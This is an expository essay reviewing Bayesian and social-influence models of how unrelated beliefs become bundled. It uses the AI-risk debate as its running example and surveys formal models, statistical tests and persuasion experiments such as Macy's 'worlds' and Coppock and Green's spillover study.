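Two beliefs that look unrelated can become correlated through reasoning alone if some piece of evidence depends on both. This makes it harder to identify the correlations that reasoning can't explain. For example, before attributing a correlation between beliefs about extinction risk and AI welfare to social influence, one would have to check that no widely known evidence bears on the two together.

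Without the jump, Ruth's belief in H would have fallen to 0.29 and Iain's would have risen to 0.57. The person who expects AI to have goals would then have been the less worried one. The pairing therefore depends on events, but it is not arbitrary in the way Axelrod's regions are, because two isolated groups with the same spread of starting beliefs would form the same pairing if they saw the same events.

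This also suggests a way to recognise faulty reasoning. Jern, Chang and Kemp note in *Bayesian Belief Polarization* that nobody following Bayes' rule can become more confident of a claim under every possible outcome. Someone who grows more afraid of AI when a new model leaps ahead, and would have grown more afraid if it had disappointed, is not updating as Ruth does.

### Freeborn's populations

Freeborn's *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs* (2024) extends this to whole populations. The agents share the same network and tables, receive the same evidence about a single node, and update perfectly. They never communicate. They differ only in their starting beliefs about the root nodes, which Freeborn draws at random between 0 and 1, so an agent's belief about one root node doesn't predict its belief about another. The evidence can be uncertain, like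 a blurred photograph. Two agents count as receiving the same evidence if it favours one answer over the other by the same ratio for both.

Freeborn distinguishes three possible outcomes as agents receive evidence. In convergence, their beliefs grow closer together. In general divergence, their beliefs spread out in all directions. In factionalization, their beliefs spread out and also become correlated, so that agents who disagree on one question increasingly disagree on others.

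In a simulation with the pressure-and-rain network, 15 agents received 20 pieces of evidence about rain. Their beliefs about both rain and pressure moved in the same direction and closer together.

Adding a barometer changes the result. The model now has two root nodes, whether the pressure is low and whether the barometer is right, and both affect what the barometer shows. A bad barometer here is reliably wrong, so it usually shows low pressure when the pressure is not low. With Freeborn's table, a low reading raises an undecided person's belief in low pressure to 74% if they give the barometer an 80% chance of being right, but lowers it to 26% if they give it a 20% chance. Among 40 simulated agents, two clusters formed. One came to think that the pressure was low and the barometer right, and the other that the pressure was not low and the barometer wrong.

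The last example adds two claims that affect whether agents trust the barometer. One is that it is an aneroid barometer (a type that uses a sealed metal capsule instead of liquid), and the other is that aneroid barometers are reliable. In the table, the barometer is likely to be right if both claims are true or both are false. Sixty agents then split into four clusters, one for each combination of beliefs about the two claims. As with the four factions in Weatherall and O'Connor's model, a survey might find almost no correlation between the two beliefs, but the combinations would still predict what people thought about the weather.

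### Why beliefs that spread out also become linked

None of these examples shows general divergence, and Freeborn argues that rational agents should never expect it. His argument depends on measuring the distance between two people in two ways. One measure compares only their probabilities for each separate claim. The other compares their probabilities for every combination of claims, such as "catastrophe, and AI has its own goals", and so takes in how each person thinks the claims are related. For both he uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If P and Q are the two people's probabilities and M is the average of the two, then

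D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log[Q(x)/M(x)],

where x runs over the combinations. In factionalization, the distance on separate claims grows while the distance on combinations shrinks. (Freeborn also offers a definition based on variance and covariance, in which factionalization makes covariance fall. This looks like a slip, since he describes beliefs as becoming more correlated.)

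Suppose two people disagree about some question and are about to learn the answer. Their total distance on combinations is their distance on that question plus the distance they expect to remain on everything else once they know the answer. Neither part can be negative, and learning the answer removes the first, so they should expect the total to shrink. If their beliefs on individual questions still move further apart, those beliefs must have become linked, so that one disagreement now shows up on several questions.

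Ruth and Iain fit this description. After the jump, they both think a catastrophe is 67% likely if AI will have its own goals and 40% likely if it will not, so they disagree about catastrophe only because they already disagreed about goals. The distance between them rises from 0.531 to 0.541 (using base-2 logarithms) when measured on separate claims, which counts that disagreement twice. It falls from 0.531 to 0.529 when measured on combinations of claims, because their views on goals have moved slightly closer.

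The argument concerns what people should expect, and Freeborn accepts that a surprising result could still move their overall outlooks further apart. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart describe two election forecasters who learn which candidates have won their primaries. Both update correctly, but the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event rises from 0.29 to 0.33.

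Learning that two questions are linked can itself divide people. In an example from *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025), two people consider one question about the economy and one about immigration. The first person gives the liberal answer to each question a 62.5% probability of being correct, and the second gives it 37.5%. Both then learn that the correct answers are either both liberal or both conservative. The first person's confidence in each liberal answer rises to 75%, and the second person's falls to 25%. Danenberg shows that, with two yes-or-no questions, this is essentially the only kind of public information that can permanently push people apart on both.

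Narayanan and Kapoor warn against mixing their worldview with that of *AI 2027*. A reader who leaned slightly towards their views on both economic change and safety would have reason to lean further towards both if the reader took the warning as evidence that the two views are either both right or both wrong.

### Whether people reason this way

Jern and colleagues tested their account on 417 people, using an invented medical case. A patient had one of four diseases, which fell into two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease was among earlier patients with the same symptoms. Participants said which class was more likely and how sure they were. They then saw two conflicting test results.

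For some participants, the tests pointed to the most common disease in the class they favoured and a rare disease in the other class. They had good reason to dismiss the second result as an error and become more confident. For others, the tests pointed to the less common disease in the favoured class and the more common one in the other, which should have made them less confident. A control group learned only that one test pointed to each class, which should not have changed their confidence.

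People tended to shift in the predicted directions. Some participants also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, after a reminder that the two tests could not both be accurate. Among these participants, 43% of those who should have become more confident did so, compared with 22% of the control group. Of those who should have become less confident, 63% did, compared with 39% of the control group. But without the reminder, the most common response among people who should have become more confident was to become less confident. Jern and colleagues describe the support for their account as "qualified", which seems fair. The setting was also favourable, since changing their minds about an imaginary disease did not put participants' friendships or reputations at risk.

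### When the evidence settles every question

Freeborn's factions depend on incomplete evidence, because agents who received enough evidence to settle every question would end up agreeing. This follows from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. As Nielsen and Stewart explain it, the theorem requires people to share a growing body of evidence that eventually settles everything they have beliefs about. It also requires, roughly, that nobody has ruled out something another person thinks possible. Each person then assigns probability 1 to the group's beliefs converging.

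Nielsen and Stewart doubt that rationality requires the second condition. The condition matters here because someone who gives V a probability of exactly zero can never learn that AI has goals, however much evidence they see.

More evidence does not always resolve disagreement, even when nobody is dogmatic, but it would for Ruth and Iain if they could watch for jumps in a long series of periods, each with the probabilities in the table. If jumps came in 80% of periods, both would learn that AI has its own goals and that a catastrophe is coming, and if they came in 60%, both would learn that neither claim is true.

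But if jumps came in 40% of periods, they would learn only that exactly one of the claims is true. The table gives the same figure for either claim, so they couldn't work out which one is true by observing more jumps. Ruth, who began confident that AI would have goals, would end up giving catastrophe a probability of 0.1, and Iain would give it 0.9. They would stay that far apart unless they got another kind of evidence, such as results from a reliable test of whether an AI has goals.

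In the real dispute, only a catastrophe, or a very long time without one, would settle the question of catastrophe beyond doubt. Until then, factions of the kind Freeborn describes could last. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) suggest that agreement on the background beliefs may resolve the dispute. For Ruth and Iain, V is a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question. If Iain came to share Ruth's view of V, they would also agree about catastrophe.

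### Bundles that people can see coming

Dorst's *Rational Polarization* raises a different objection to these models. A standard Bayesian cannot predict which way their own beliefs will move, because expecting to be more confident of something tomorrow is already a reason to be more confident today. But people can often predict how joining a university or a profession will change their politics.

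*Polarization is not standard Bayesian*, a shorter essay of his, applies this to bundles of beliefs. Its example is Nathan, who has no political opinions. He gives 50% to the claim that abortion is wrong and 50% to the claim that guns increase safety. He sees no connection between the claims, so he also gives 50% to the possibility that they are both true or both false. He is about to start following politics, and he knows that most people who do so end up accepting both claims or rejecting both.

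Suppose he thinks there is at least a 40% chance that he will become at least 70% sure that both are true, and the same chance that he will become at least 70% sure that both are false. Then he should expect his future confidence that they are either both true or both false to average at least 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. His current confidence is only 50%, so he is breaking the rule.

Nathan could avoid this by treating the two claims as connected from the start, perhaps because one party might be right about most things. Dorst answers with a more general proof, which assumes only that Nathan doesn't expect to come to see the claims as more opposed than he does now, and that he expects his opinions on them to move together. Dorst thinks the standard model should make room for people who are unsure what it is rational for them to believe, and he doesn't conclude that Nathan is irrational.

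Ruth and Iain do not break the rule. After the jump, their confidence that H and V are either both true or both false rises from 50% to 66% for Ruth and 61% for Iain. Without a jump, it would have fallen to 27% for Ruth and 39% for Iain. For each of them, the two possible results average 50% when weighted by how likely that person thought a jump was. They could still have known in advance that they would come to disagree about catastrophe, because their views on it move apart whether or not there is a jump. This may be what Freeborn means by saying, in the dissertation *Polarization and Factionalization for Agents with Multiple, Related Beliefs*, that people can sometimes rationally anticipate polarization.

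The same test could apply to newcomers to the AI debate. The standard model does not explain a change in views if someone joining an AI safety organisation can predict which set of views they will hold in a year but has not already moved towards it. It might explain a change that was as likely to go in one direction as the other.

### Where the starting beliefs come from

Freeborn's agents agree from the start about a great deal, including how to interpret evidence, whereas people in the AI debate disagree about what it means. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor expect even rapid technical progress to change society slowly, so they might put nearly the same number in every cell of the table. A jump in capability would then leave their view of catastrophe almost unchanged. Assuming agreement makes the model less like the AI debate, but it also makes Freeborn's result more striking, because it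 shows that people can form factions even when they interpret evidence the same way.

A larger gap is that the model doesn't explain where the starting beliefs come from. Freeborn draws them at random, which is reasonable for showing what could happen but leaves open how Ruth arrived at her 0.9. She may have worked it out from what she knows about how companies train AI, or she may equally have picked it up from colleagues. In the second case, social influence produced the belief that divided her from Iain, and reasoning produced the rest of the bundle. A survey would show the same bundle in either case.

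Public events are no easier to interpret. Freeborn and colleagues describe polls taken before and after Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified to the Senate in 2018. Ford had accused Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court nominee, of sexual assault. Before the testimony, 42% of Americans were unsure whom to believe. Days later only 22% were unsure, and 73% of Democrats believed Ford while 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. People could have reached those positions by reasoning about the same testimony from different background beliefs about the two witnesses, or by listening to their own party.

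## Models that combine both, and how to tell the causes apart

Reasoning and social influence can also work together, as they may have in the dispute over Ford and Kavanaugh. In several models, each belief depends partly on a person's other beliefs and partly on what other people think.

### Logical links inside a network

Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2016), in *Network science on belief system dynamics under logic constraints*, built a model of this kind and illustrated it with American opinion about invading Iraq. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, made a case to the UN Security Council that they reduce to three statements: Saddam Hussein had a stockpile of weapons of mass destruction, these weapons were a present danger to the world, and a preemptive invasion would be a just war. In Powell's reasoning, anyone sure of the first statement should accept the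 other two.

The model updates everyone's beliefs in steps:

X(k + 1) = A W X(k) Cᵀ + (I − A) X(0).

- X(k) is a table of beliefs at step k, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. An entry of 1 means certainty that the statement is true, 0 means certainty that it is false, and 0.5 means complete uncertainty.
- W holds the weight that each person gives to everyone's beliefs, including their own. Each row adds up to 1.
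- C holds the logical links. Each row shows how far belief in one statement depends on belief in each of the others and on itself, and also adds up to 1. The raised T means that the rows and columns of C swap places.
- A holds each person's openness to influence, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open).
- X(0) is the table of starting beliefs. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so I − A is how firmly each person holds on to their starting beliefs.

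Suppose that the beliefs Ana hears, weighted by how much she listens to each person, average 0.9 on the weapons and 0.1 on the justice of a war. If she sees no link between the two, the 0.1 stays the same. If she thinks the justice of the war depends entirely on the weapons, the third row of C is (1, 0, 0), and 0.9 replaces the 0.1. If her openness is 0.8 and her starting belief that the war would be just is 0.1, her new belief is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

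Friedkin and colleagues simulated a population that began confident that Iraq had the weapons, unsure that they were a danger and doubtful that a war would be just. Without logical links between these statements, people fully open to influence reached a consensus on each one separately and rejected the war. With Powell's links, they came to accept all three. The same links explain how support could collapse when nobody found any weapons. The starting beliefs are only illustrative, since a slight majority of Americans favoured invading in polls before the speech.

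People who share the same logic can still disagree. If some firmly accept the central statement and others firmly reject it, the logical links between statements lead the first group to accept everything and the second to reject everything. A few stubborn people can also pull everyone else to their view. In one simulation, a few sceptics who never moved from 0.1 on any statement eventually brought everyone else down to 0.1.

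The last simulation has six policymakers. Three think the justice of the war depends on the weapons, and three see no such link. All six start at least 84% sure of the weapons and at most 16% sure that a war would be just. But five of them give 80% of their weight to the same person, who sees the link, and all six end up about 94% sure of all three statements. The three who see no link therefore end up with the whole bundle of beliefs, even though that link produced it.

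This case is closer to the AI debate than the simulations with a shared logic, because the camps disagree about how the beliefs are linked. Someone could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that the speed of economic change and the danger from AI are largely separate questions, and still adopt both of the AI Futures Project's conclusions from colleagues.

Friedkin and colleagues point out that researchers could estimate the logical links between beliefs from how those beliefs change over time. But when everyone shares the same links, the equation gives the same result whether people average what they hear and then reason from it, or average the conclusions that others have already reasoned out. A full record of everyone's beliefs would therefore not distinguish the two.

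### Topics that overlap

In Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2020), *Emergence of polarized ideological opinions in multidimensional topic spaces*, the connection between topics works through conversation. Two topics overlap if some of the same arguments bear on both, so hearing someone's view on one topic also moves the listener on the other. For two topics, *u* and *v*, person *i*'s opinion on *v* changes at the rate

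dxᵢᵛ/dt = −xᵢᵛ + K Σⱼ Lᵢⱼ(t) tanh(α[xⱼᵛ + cos(δ) xⱼᵘ]).

An opinion *x* is positive for support and negative for opposition, and its size measures the strength of conviction. The term −xᵢᵛ makes opinions fade when nobody reinforces them. K is the strength of social influence, and Lᵢⱼ(t) is 1 if *i* and *j* are in contact at time *t* and 0 otherwise. People are more likely to contact those whose opinions are close to theirs. The function tanh keeps each person's influence between −1 and 1, however extreme their opinion. The parameter α measures how controversial the topics are. When it is high, even people with moderate opinions have a strong influence. The overlap between topics, cos(δ), is 0 for unrelated topics and 1 for identical ones.

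In simulations with 1,000 agents, everyone drifted to neutrality when the topics were uncontroversial. When the two topics were controversial and did not overlap, the agents split into four groups, one for each combination of views, and the correlation between the two opinions was 0.02. With an overlap of 0.71, they formed two groups and the correlation was almost 1.

Much smaller overlaps can have the same effect. In a simplified version of the model, neutrality breaks down once α exceeds

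α_c = 1 / (2Km⟨a⟩[1 + cos(δ)]),

where *m* is the number of people someone contacts when active and ⟨a⟩ is how often the average person is active. Near this threshold, when the overlap is close to zero, even a tiny overlap is enough to produce two aligned camps. The strength of a correlation therefore says little about the strength of the logical link behind it. The formula also implies that if people talk more often, less controversial topics can line up.

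Beliefs about two unrelated topics can become correlated if a third topic overlaps with both. In simulations with three topics, the correlation between two unrelated ones was 0.15 when the third was unrelated to either, and almost 1 when it overlapped with both. The idea that future AI will be something like a new species could connect beliefs about extinction risk and AI welfare in this way.

Baumann and colleagues compared the model with answers to 67 questions in a 2016 survey of American voters. Views on which bathrooms transgender people should use correlated at 0.44 with views on a border wall with Mexico, but views on whether voting is a duty had almost no correlation with views on Barack Obama's health care law. The model can produce both patterns. Researchers can't tell from the survey whether social influence caused either pattern, because it recorded neither respondents' contacts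 nor changes in their opinions. Baumann and colleagues knew of no data set that covered many topics and recorded both contacts and opinion changes.

### Homophily, importance and small issues

*Ideological polarization in static networks* (Di Ciocco, Pérez-Martínez and colleagues, 2025) runs a version of this model on a fixed network of 10,000 agents. Homophily largely determined whether the population polarised, and overlap between topics determined whether the opposing opinions lined up across them. With no overlap, two aligned camps never formed, however strong the homophily. When the topics overlapped somewhat, very strong homophily could preserve all four combinations of views, because the four groups had so little influence on one another.

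This seems to conflict with the models of Axelrod and of Weatherall and O'Connor, in which unrelated beliefs line up without any overlap. The starting conditions may explain part of the difference. Di Ciocco and colleagues spread opinions evenly over a large population, so every combination of views begins with plenty of supporters who can reinforce one another. In a small community, one combination could die out by chance. Homophily alone therefore doesn't imply that a community's unrelated beliefs should correlate.

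People also care about some issues much more than others. *When minor issues matter* (Mintz, Simonson and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each issue a weight. The similarity of two people is the total weight of the issues on which they agree. If it is above a threshold, one person copies the other's view on a randomly chosen issue. If it is below the threshold, that person adopts the opposite of the other's view on that issue. Two exactly opposed camps are most likely to form when one or two issues carry nearly all the weight. If people in the AI debate chose their friends and enemies almost entirely by their views on extinction, then under this model their other views would probably line up too.

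Adding a minor issue can undo a split between camps. In one simulation by Mintz and colleagues, three issues each had a weight of about a third, and the threshold for friendship was just above a third. Two people who agreed on only one issue were therefore enemies, and the population formed two opposed camps. The researchers then added a fourth issue with a weight of 0.0017. People who agreed on one major issue and the minor one were now just similar enough to be friends, and the camps dissolved into a lasting mixture of all 16 combinations of views. The effect requires particular weights and some random changes of opinion, but the researchers found no case in which an added issue made polarisation more likely. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, by contrast, an extra topic usually made splits more common.

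### What people think others believe

In most of these models, people respond directly to one another's opinions. *Networks of Beliefs* (Dalege, Galesic and Olsson, 2024) points out that people can respond only to what they think others believe, which may be wrong. It distinguishes three kinds of conflict, which it calls dissonance. Personal dissonance is conflict among a person's own beliefs, such as thinking that vaccines are both effective and dangerous. Social dissonance is conflict between a person's beliefs and those they attribute to their friends. External dissonance arises when friends turn out not to believe what the person thought they did.

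In this theory, conflict changes beliefs only if people pay attention to it, and they may attend to different kinds of conflict on different issues. Someone might care most about consistency when choosing a candidate and most about their friends' opinions when choosing clothes. Dalege and colleagues found support for their assumptions and predictions in two surveys, of 973 and 669 people. If they are right, coherence may explain some of the AI safety community's beliefs and social influence others. A researcher could work out a forecast of AI progress carefully but adopt their friends' view on AI welfare.

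In the theory, people can also conform to a consensus that does not exist. New employees at an AI safety organisation who overestimate their colleagues' pessimism may become more pessimistic, which makes their initial estimate more accurate. Zimmaro and Olsson add a distinction between what people believe and what they express. A survey might therefore make beliefs look more tightly bundled than they are, if some people give the answers they think their group expects.

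### Tests that separate the explanations

Social influence and internal coherence can both shape the same person's beliefs, so no single result is likely to rule either out. But some results are much more likely under one explanation than the other.

| Test | If the beliefs support one another | If people adopt them from others | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do unrelated beliefs correlate? | Usually not | Often | Some evidence or a third question may link them |
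| Does the correlation vanish among people who match on a suspected common cause? | Yes, if the cause is the belief they reason from | Some of it should remain | A poor measure of the cause leaves a false remainder |
| Does another community combine the same beliefs differently? | Only if its evidence or starting beliefs differ | Often, if the communities have little contact | Both may have the same slight leaning |
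| Does persuading people on one question change their views on another? | Yes, if the second depends on the first | Not directly | People may have learned the link from their group |
| Do people outside the community show the bundle? | Yes, if they know the evidence and have thought about it | Weakly or not at all | Outsiders may have met the whole package in the media |
| Did the ties or the beliefs come first? | Beliefs can come before ties | Ties come first | A shared trait can produce both |

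For the second test, researchers often use the partial correlation, which estimates how strongly X and Y would correlate among people with the same value of Z:

r_XY·Z = (r_XY − r_XZ r_YZ) / √[(1 − r_XZ²)(1 − r_YZ²)].

Suppose that worry about extinction and concern for AI welfare each correlate at 0.6 with a taste for thought experiments, and at 0.36 with each other. Since 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36, the partial correlation between the two beliefs, controlling for the taste, is zero, and the taste could explain the whole link. But if 30% of the variation in questionnaire scores for the taste is random error, the two correlations of 0.6 would shrink to about 0.5, and the partial correlation would rise to about 0.14. A researcher might then wrongly attribute the remaining correlation to social influence.

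A difference between communities is good evidence that history or social influence matters, but similarity is weaker evidence against it. *Multidimensional Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (Abedinzadeh and Akyol, 2026) models people who listen to their peers and to outside sources, such as podcasts, and give more weight to sources closer to their own views. If these influences are not too strong, the population always settles into a state that depends only on its members' fixed underlying opinions, their network and their sources, not on the opinions they first express. Two isolated communities that were alike in those respects would therefore form the same bundle, even though social influence had helped to produce it.

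The result of a persuasion experiment depends on which belief the experimenter tries to change. With Powell's links, persuading people that Iraq has no weapons also makes them doubt the war, but persuading them that the war would be unjust doesn't change their belief about the weapons. Similarly, someone could stop supporting a slowdown in AI because it seems unenforceable and remain just as worried about catastrophe, which would not count against the coherence explanation. An experiment should therefore try to change a belief that people are likely to reason from, such as their belief about when powerful AI will arrive.

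Spillover shows that two beliefs are linked in people's minds, but not how they became linked. People who learned by watching others which views go together, as in Goldberg and Stein's model, could also revise one belief after changing another. The most informative result would be spillover between two beliefs with no plausible evidential link.

### Why friendship data rarely settle the question

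Researchers usually can't settle the last test in the table by recording who became friends with whom and when each person changed their mind. Shalizi and Thomas show that this is because a trait the researchers haven't measured can affect both people's friendships and their beliefs.

Suppose half of a population enjoys thought experiments, and people befriend only those who share their taste. Each person considers AI welfare once, at a random time. Those who enjoy thought experiments decide in favour of it 60% of the time, and the rest do so 20% of the time. Nobody influences anybody. If someone's friend has already decided in favour, the friend probably enjoys thought experiments, so this person probably does too. Their chance of deciding in favour is therefore 50%, compared with 33% if the friend decided against. The friendship comes first, then the friend's belief, then the person's own,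 which is the same order we would see if the friend had persuaded them.

In this example, comparing people with the same taste would remove the false effect, but researchers have to know which trait matters and measure it well. Shalizi and Thomas also reject a test for influence that relies on one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, a researcher might expect influence to run mainly from Joey to Ian, and similarity to work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas give an example in which this asymmetry appears without any influence.

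Social influence can also be mistaken for another cause. If a survey found that philosophers worry more about AI than engineers do, philosophers' training might seem to be the cause when they had in fact copied other philosophers.

Random assignment avoids the problem by breaking the connection between people's traits and the influences they are exposed to. For example, an AI safety fellowship could assign its fellows to discussion groups at random and see whether their views moved towards those of their group. Without random assignment, researchers have to assume that they have measured every trait that matters, or that influence and friendship follow a particular mathematical form.

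### Whether unrelated beliefs should make people doubt themselves

Some writers think we can skip most of these tests. They argue that if the issues in a bundle are unrelated, reasoning can't explain the bundle, so people who hold all of it should doubt it. Verlan Lewis and Hyrum Lewis argue in *The Myth of Left and Right* (2023) that no underlying principle unites the positions of either side in American politics, and that people adopt them from their political tribe. Hedden's *The Rational Partisan* quotes their conclusion that neither party "has a monopoly on truth".

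Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You’re Right About Everything?*, gives a more detailed argument, using a survey of 406 Americans. Support for a higher minimum wage correlated at 0.44 with the belief that police unfairly target African Americans, and a single left-right dimension accounted for 44% of the variation in answers to nine political questions. Joshi argues that if one side were right about all of them, the other would have to be wrong about all of them, which would be strange. If physicists and members of the public took a hard physics quiz, the physicists' answers would cluster around the truth, but the public's would scatter, because ignorance alone wouldn't lead people to the same wrong answers. Joshi finds it more plausible that neither side is right about everything, and that members of both sides hold some of their views for reasons unrelated to the truth.

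Joshi accepts that one basic mistake can cause many related ones. For example, an engineer with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will get a whole series of calculations wrong. This concession greatly weakens Joshi's argument as applied to the central beliefs about AI risk, because beliefs about when AI will arrive, whether we will lose control of it and whether to slow down are related. If Kokotajlo or Narayanan is wrong about how quickly AI will improve itself, that one mistake could account for most of his others. The argument is stronger against someone who also holds their camp's usual views on unrelated questions.

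Even then, the beliefs may be linked indirectly, since a chain of separate links could connect a bundle without one principle that unites everything in it. But correlations weaken quickly along such a chain. Suppose that expecting powerful AI soon correlates at 0.5 with expecting AIs to have goals of their own, and that expectation correlates at 0.5 with concern for AIs' welfare. If nothing else connects the first belief with the third, they should correlate at only about 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). A much stronger correlation would need another explanation, such as the amplification in Baumann and colleagues' model.

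A shared disposition could also make one side wrong about many unrelated questions. Joshi considers this the most promising reply, and draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that conservatives respond to loyalty, authority and sanctity more than liberals do. If those responses mislead people, conservatives could be wrong about a wide range of issues. If they reveal moral truths, liberals could be wrong instead. Similarly, a habit of dismissing speculative arguments could lead someone to reach, or avoid, several wrong conclusions about AI.

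Hedden argues that belonging to a cluster should make people more confident that they are right about everything. In his model, some people think for themselves and have a better than even chance of being right on each question. Others pick a leader at random and copy all of the leader's answers. If each independent thinker has a 60% chance of being right on each of ten questions, the chance of getting all ten right is only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But any other particular set of answers is even less likely, so in a large enough population the independent thinkers will cluster around the truth. Any other cluster must consist of followers. So if there are two clusters, and someone at the centre of one has no other evidence about which is which, they have about a 50% chance of being right about everything.

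On the questions that divide the clusters, however, the same person's confidence in each answer should fall from 60% to about 50%. Hedden and Joshi therefore agree that, without other evidence, belonging to one of two opposed clusters is a reason to be less sure of the disputed answers. Hedden adds that people often have other evidence, including the arguments about each question.

The cluster around the truth could also be very faint. Among 1,000 independent thinkers with these abilities, we would expect about six to get all ten answers right and about four to give any particular set of answers with one mistake. A survey of a few hundred AI experts would not reveal this difference. If each person had a 90% chance of being right on each question, about 349 would get all ten right, and the cluster would be obvious. Hedden's argument therefore gives little support to a well-known camp unless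 its members are highly reliable and think independently. A good record on AI capabilities is some evidence of reliability, but that reliability may not extend to questions such as whether AIs can suffer.

Deferring to a group can be a sensible way to seek the truth. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) attributes people's greater trust in their own side to their inference that its members are more likely to be right. Someone new to AI safety may be reasoning well when they trust a group with a good forecasting record, even on questions they have not studied, but their agreement adds little independent evidence that the group is right.

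Hedden suggests that the shape of a cluster may help identify this kind of deference. Many independent thinkers who cluster around the truth should differ from the most common set of answers on one or two questions, while people who copy a leader on everything should give exactly the same answers. The difference would be less clear if followers copied only some of the leader's views, as many people in the AI debate probably do. Researchers could still look for this difference if a survey published each respondent's full set of answers as well as the correlations.

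## Experiments on persuasion and social influence

A survey records what people believe after their own reasoning and their friends have influenced them for years. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who sees other people's opinions or reads a persuasive article, and then compare the groups. Most of these experiments are about ordinary politics, but a few since 2024 have been about AI.

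### Rerunning history

If unrelated beliefs become linked by accident, the links should differ each time the process runs. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, with two experiments on 4,581 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. In each experiment, the researchers randomly divided participants among ten groups, or "worlds", and nobody knew that the other worlds existed.

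Participants said whether they agreed with up to 20 statements about subjects such as robot lawyers, a ban on cryptocurrencies and whether life will be better in 100 years. The researchers had picked statements on which few people already had an opinion. In eight of the worlds, a statement appeared in blue if Democrats had so far been more likely to agree with it and in red if Republicans had. Each answer could change the colour the next person saw. In the other two worlds every statement was purple, so participants answered without knowing how others had.

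In the first experiment, which had 2,271 participants, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement in the isolated worlds. In the worlds with social influence, the average gap between the parties was 29 percentage points among strong partisans and 21 among the rest, compared with about 10 and 8 in the isolated worlds. In one world, Republican majorities ended up favouring great books, obedience and gas engines, while Democratic majorities favoured robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty. Someone who knew only that world could probably have come up with a reason for most of these differences.

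But on 13 of the 20 issues, the parties swapped sides between worlds. For example, Democrats favoured a statement about genetic information and Republicans opposed it in two worlds, while the reverse happened in two others. Counting even small gaps, any two worlds with influence differed 49% of the time over which party favoured a statement more, about as often as expected by chance.

The correlations between statements were just as unstable. Of the 190 pairs of statements, 129 had a significant correlation in at least one world with influence. Yet the correlations in one world explained, on average, only 3% of the variation in the correlations in another. People who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies tended to be pessimistic about the next century in two worlds (*r* was −0.23 and −0.18) and optimistic about it in a third (0.20).

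Much depended on who answered first. The gap between the parties among the first ten people to see a statement correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone after them. The gap in the isolated worlds, which measures how much the statement itself appealed to each party, correlated with that later gap at only 0.18 (Macy and colleagues give 0.43 in another passage).

In the second experiment, 2,310 new participants did two tasks before giving their own opinions. They picked the most plausible explanation for their party's position, then predicted which party would be more likely to agree, for a chance at $100. The researchers expected the prize to strengthen social influence, but it became weaker, apparently because the extra tasks made people think about how each statement might appeal to each party. The later answers now correlated at only 0.42 with the first ten and at 0.69 with those in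 the isolated worlds. This pattern looks more like the simulations of DellaPosta and colleagues, in which social influence enlarges an existing slight leaning. The same 20 statements could therefore produce bundles that were mostly accidental or fairly predictable, depending on how much attention people paid to the content.

The design also made it hard for a split to reverse. The colours showed which party was keener but not by how much, so a narrow lead looked the same as a large one. Macy and colleagues chose this deliberately because of an earlier experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. A reanalysis of that experiment had found that the groups who could see what was popular were gradually converging on the choices of people who could not. Macy and colleagues found no such convergence in their own data, though they accept that it might have appeared in a longer experiment.

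The results apply most naturally to AI questions that were new when the camps first met them, such as whether AIs could have welfare. A few early writers could have settled which side each camp took on such a question. They would have had less influence over views on whether people could control a superintelligence, since the arguments about that are more persuasive in themselves. The AI debate also differs from the experiment because its camps formed partly around the beliefs we are trying to explain, whereas Macy and colleagues' participants were Democrats or Republicans before they saw the statements.

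### Whether a change in one belief spreads

Converse called a correlation between opinions "static" constraint, and the effect of a change in one opinion on another "dynamic" constraint. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, tested for dynamic constraint in several experiments.

The largest experiment used four newspaper opinion pieces, which argued for libertarian positions on transport spending, a flat tax, veterans' health care and Wall Street regulation. All four criticised government waste or interference in markets. Each participant read one piece or none, then answered four questions on each of the four topics. Coppock and Green ran the experiment on two online samples, from Mechanical Turk and Lucid, and on an "elite" sample of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance. The effects below are in standard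 deviations.

| Sample | People | Average correlation between topics | Effect on the article's own topic | Effect on the other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 3,001 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.00 | 0.245 | −0.02 |
| Elite | 2,181 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The articles changed people's minds about their own topics and almost nothing else. Of 144 estimated effects on the other topics, nine were significant, and none remained so after a correction for the number of tests. Coppock and Green questioned people again ten days and a month later. The direct effects had faded somewhat but were still there, and no spillover had appeared in the meantime. Across the three samples, the average effect on the other topics was −1.7% of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from −8% to 6%. (The article printed the figure as 1.4%, which *Errata On Coppock and Green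 (2022)* corrects.)

This counts against a strong form of the coherence explanation, in which the beliefs in a bundle support one another. People who reasoned from a general principle about government would apply a lesson from veterans' hospitals to the railways. If they don't, something other than continual reasoning from one topic to the next must keep their opinions aligned.

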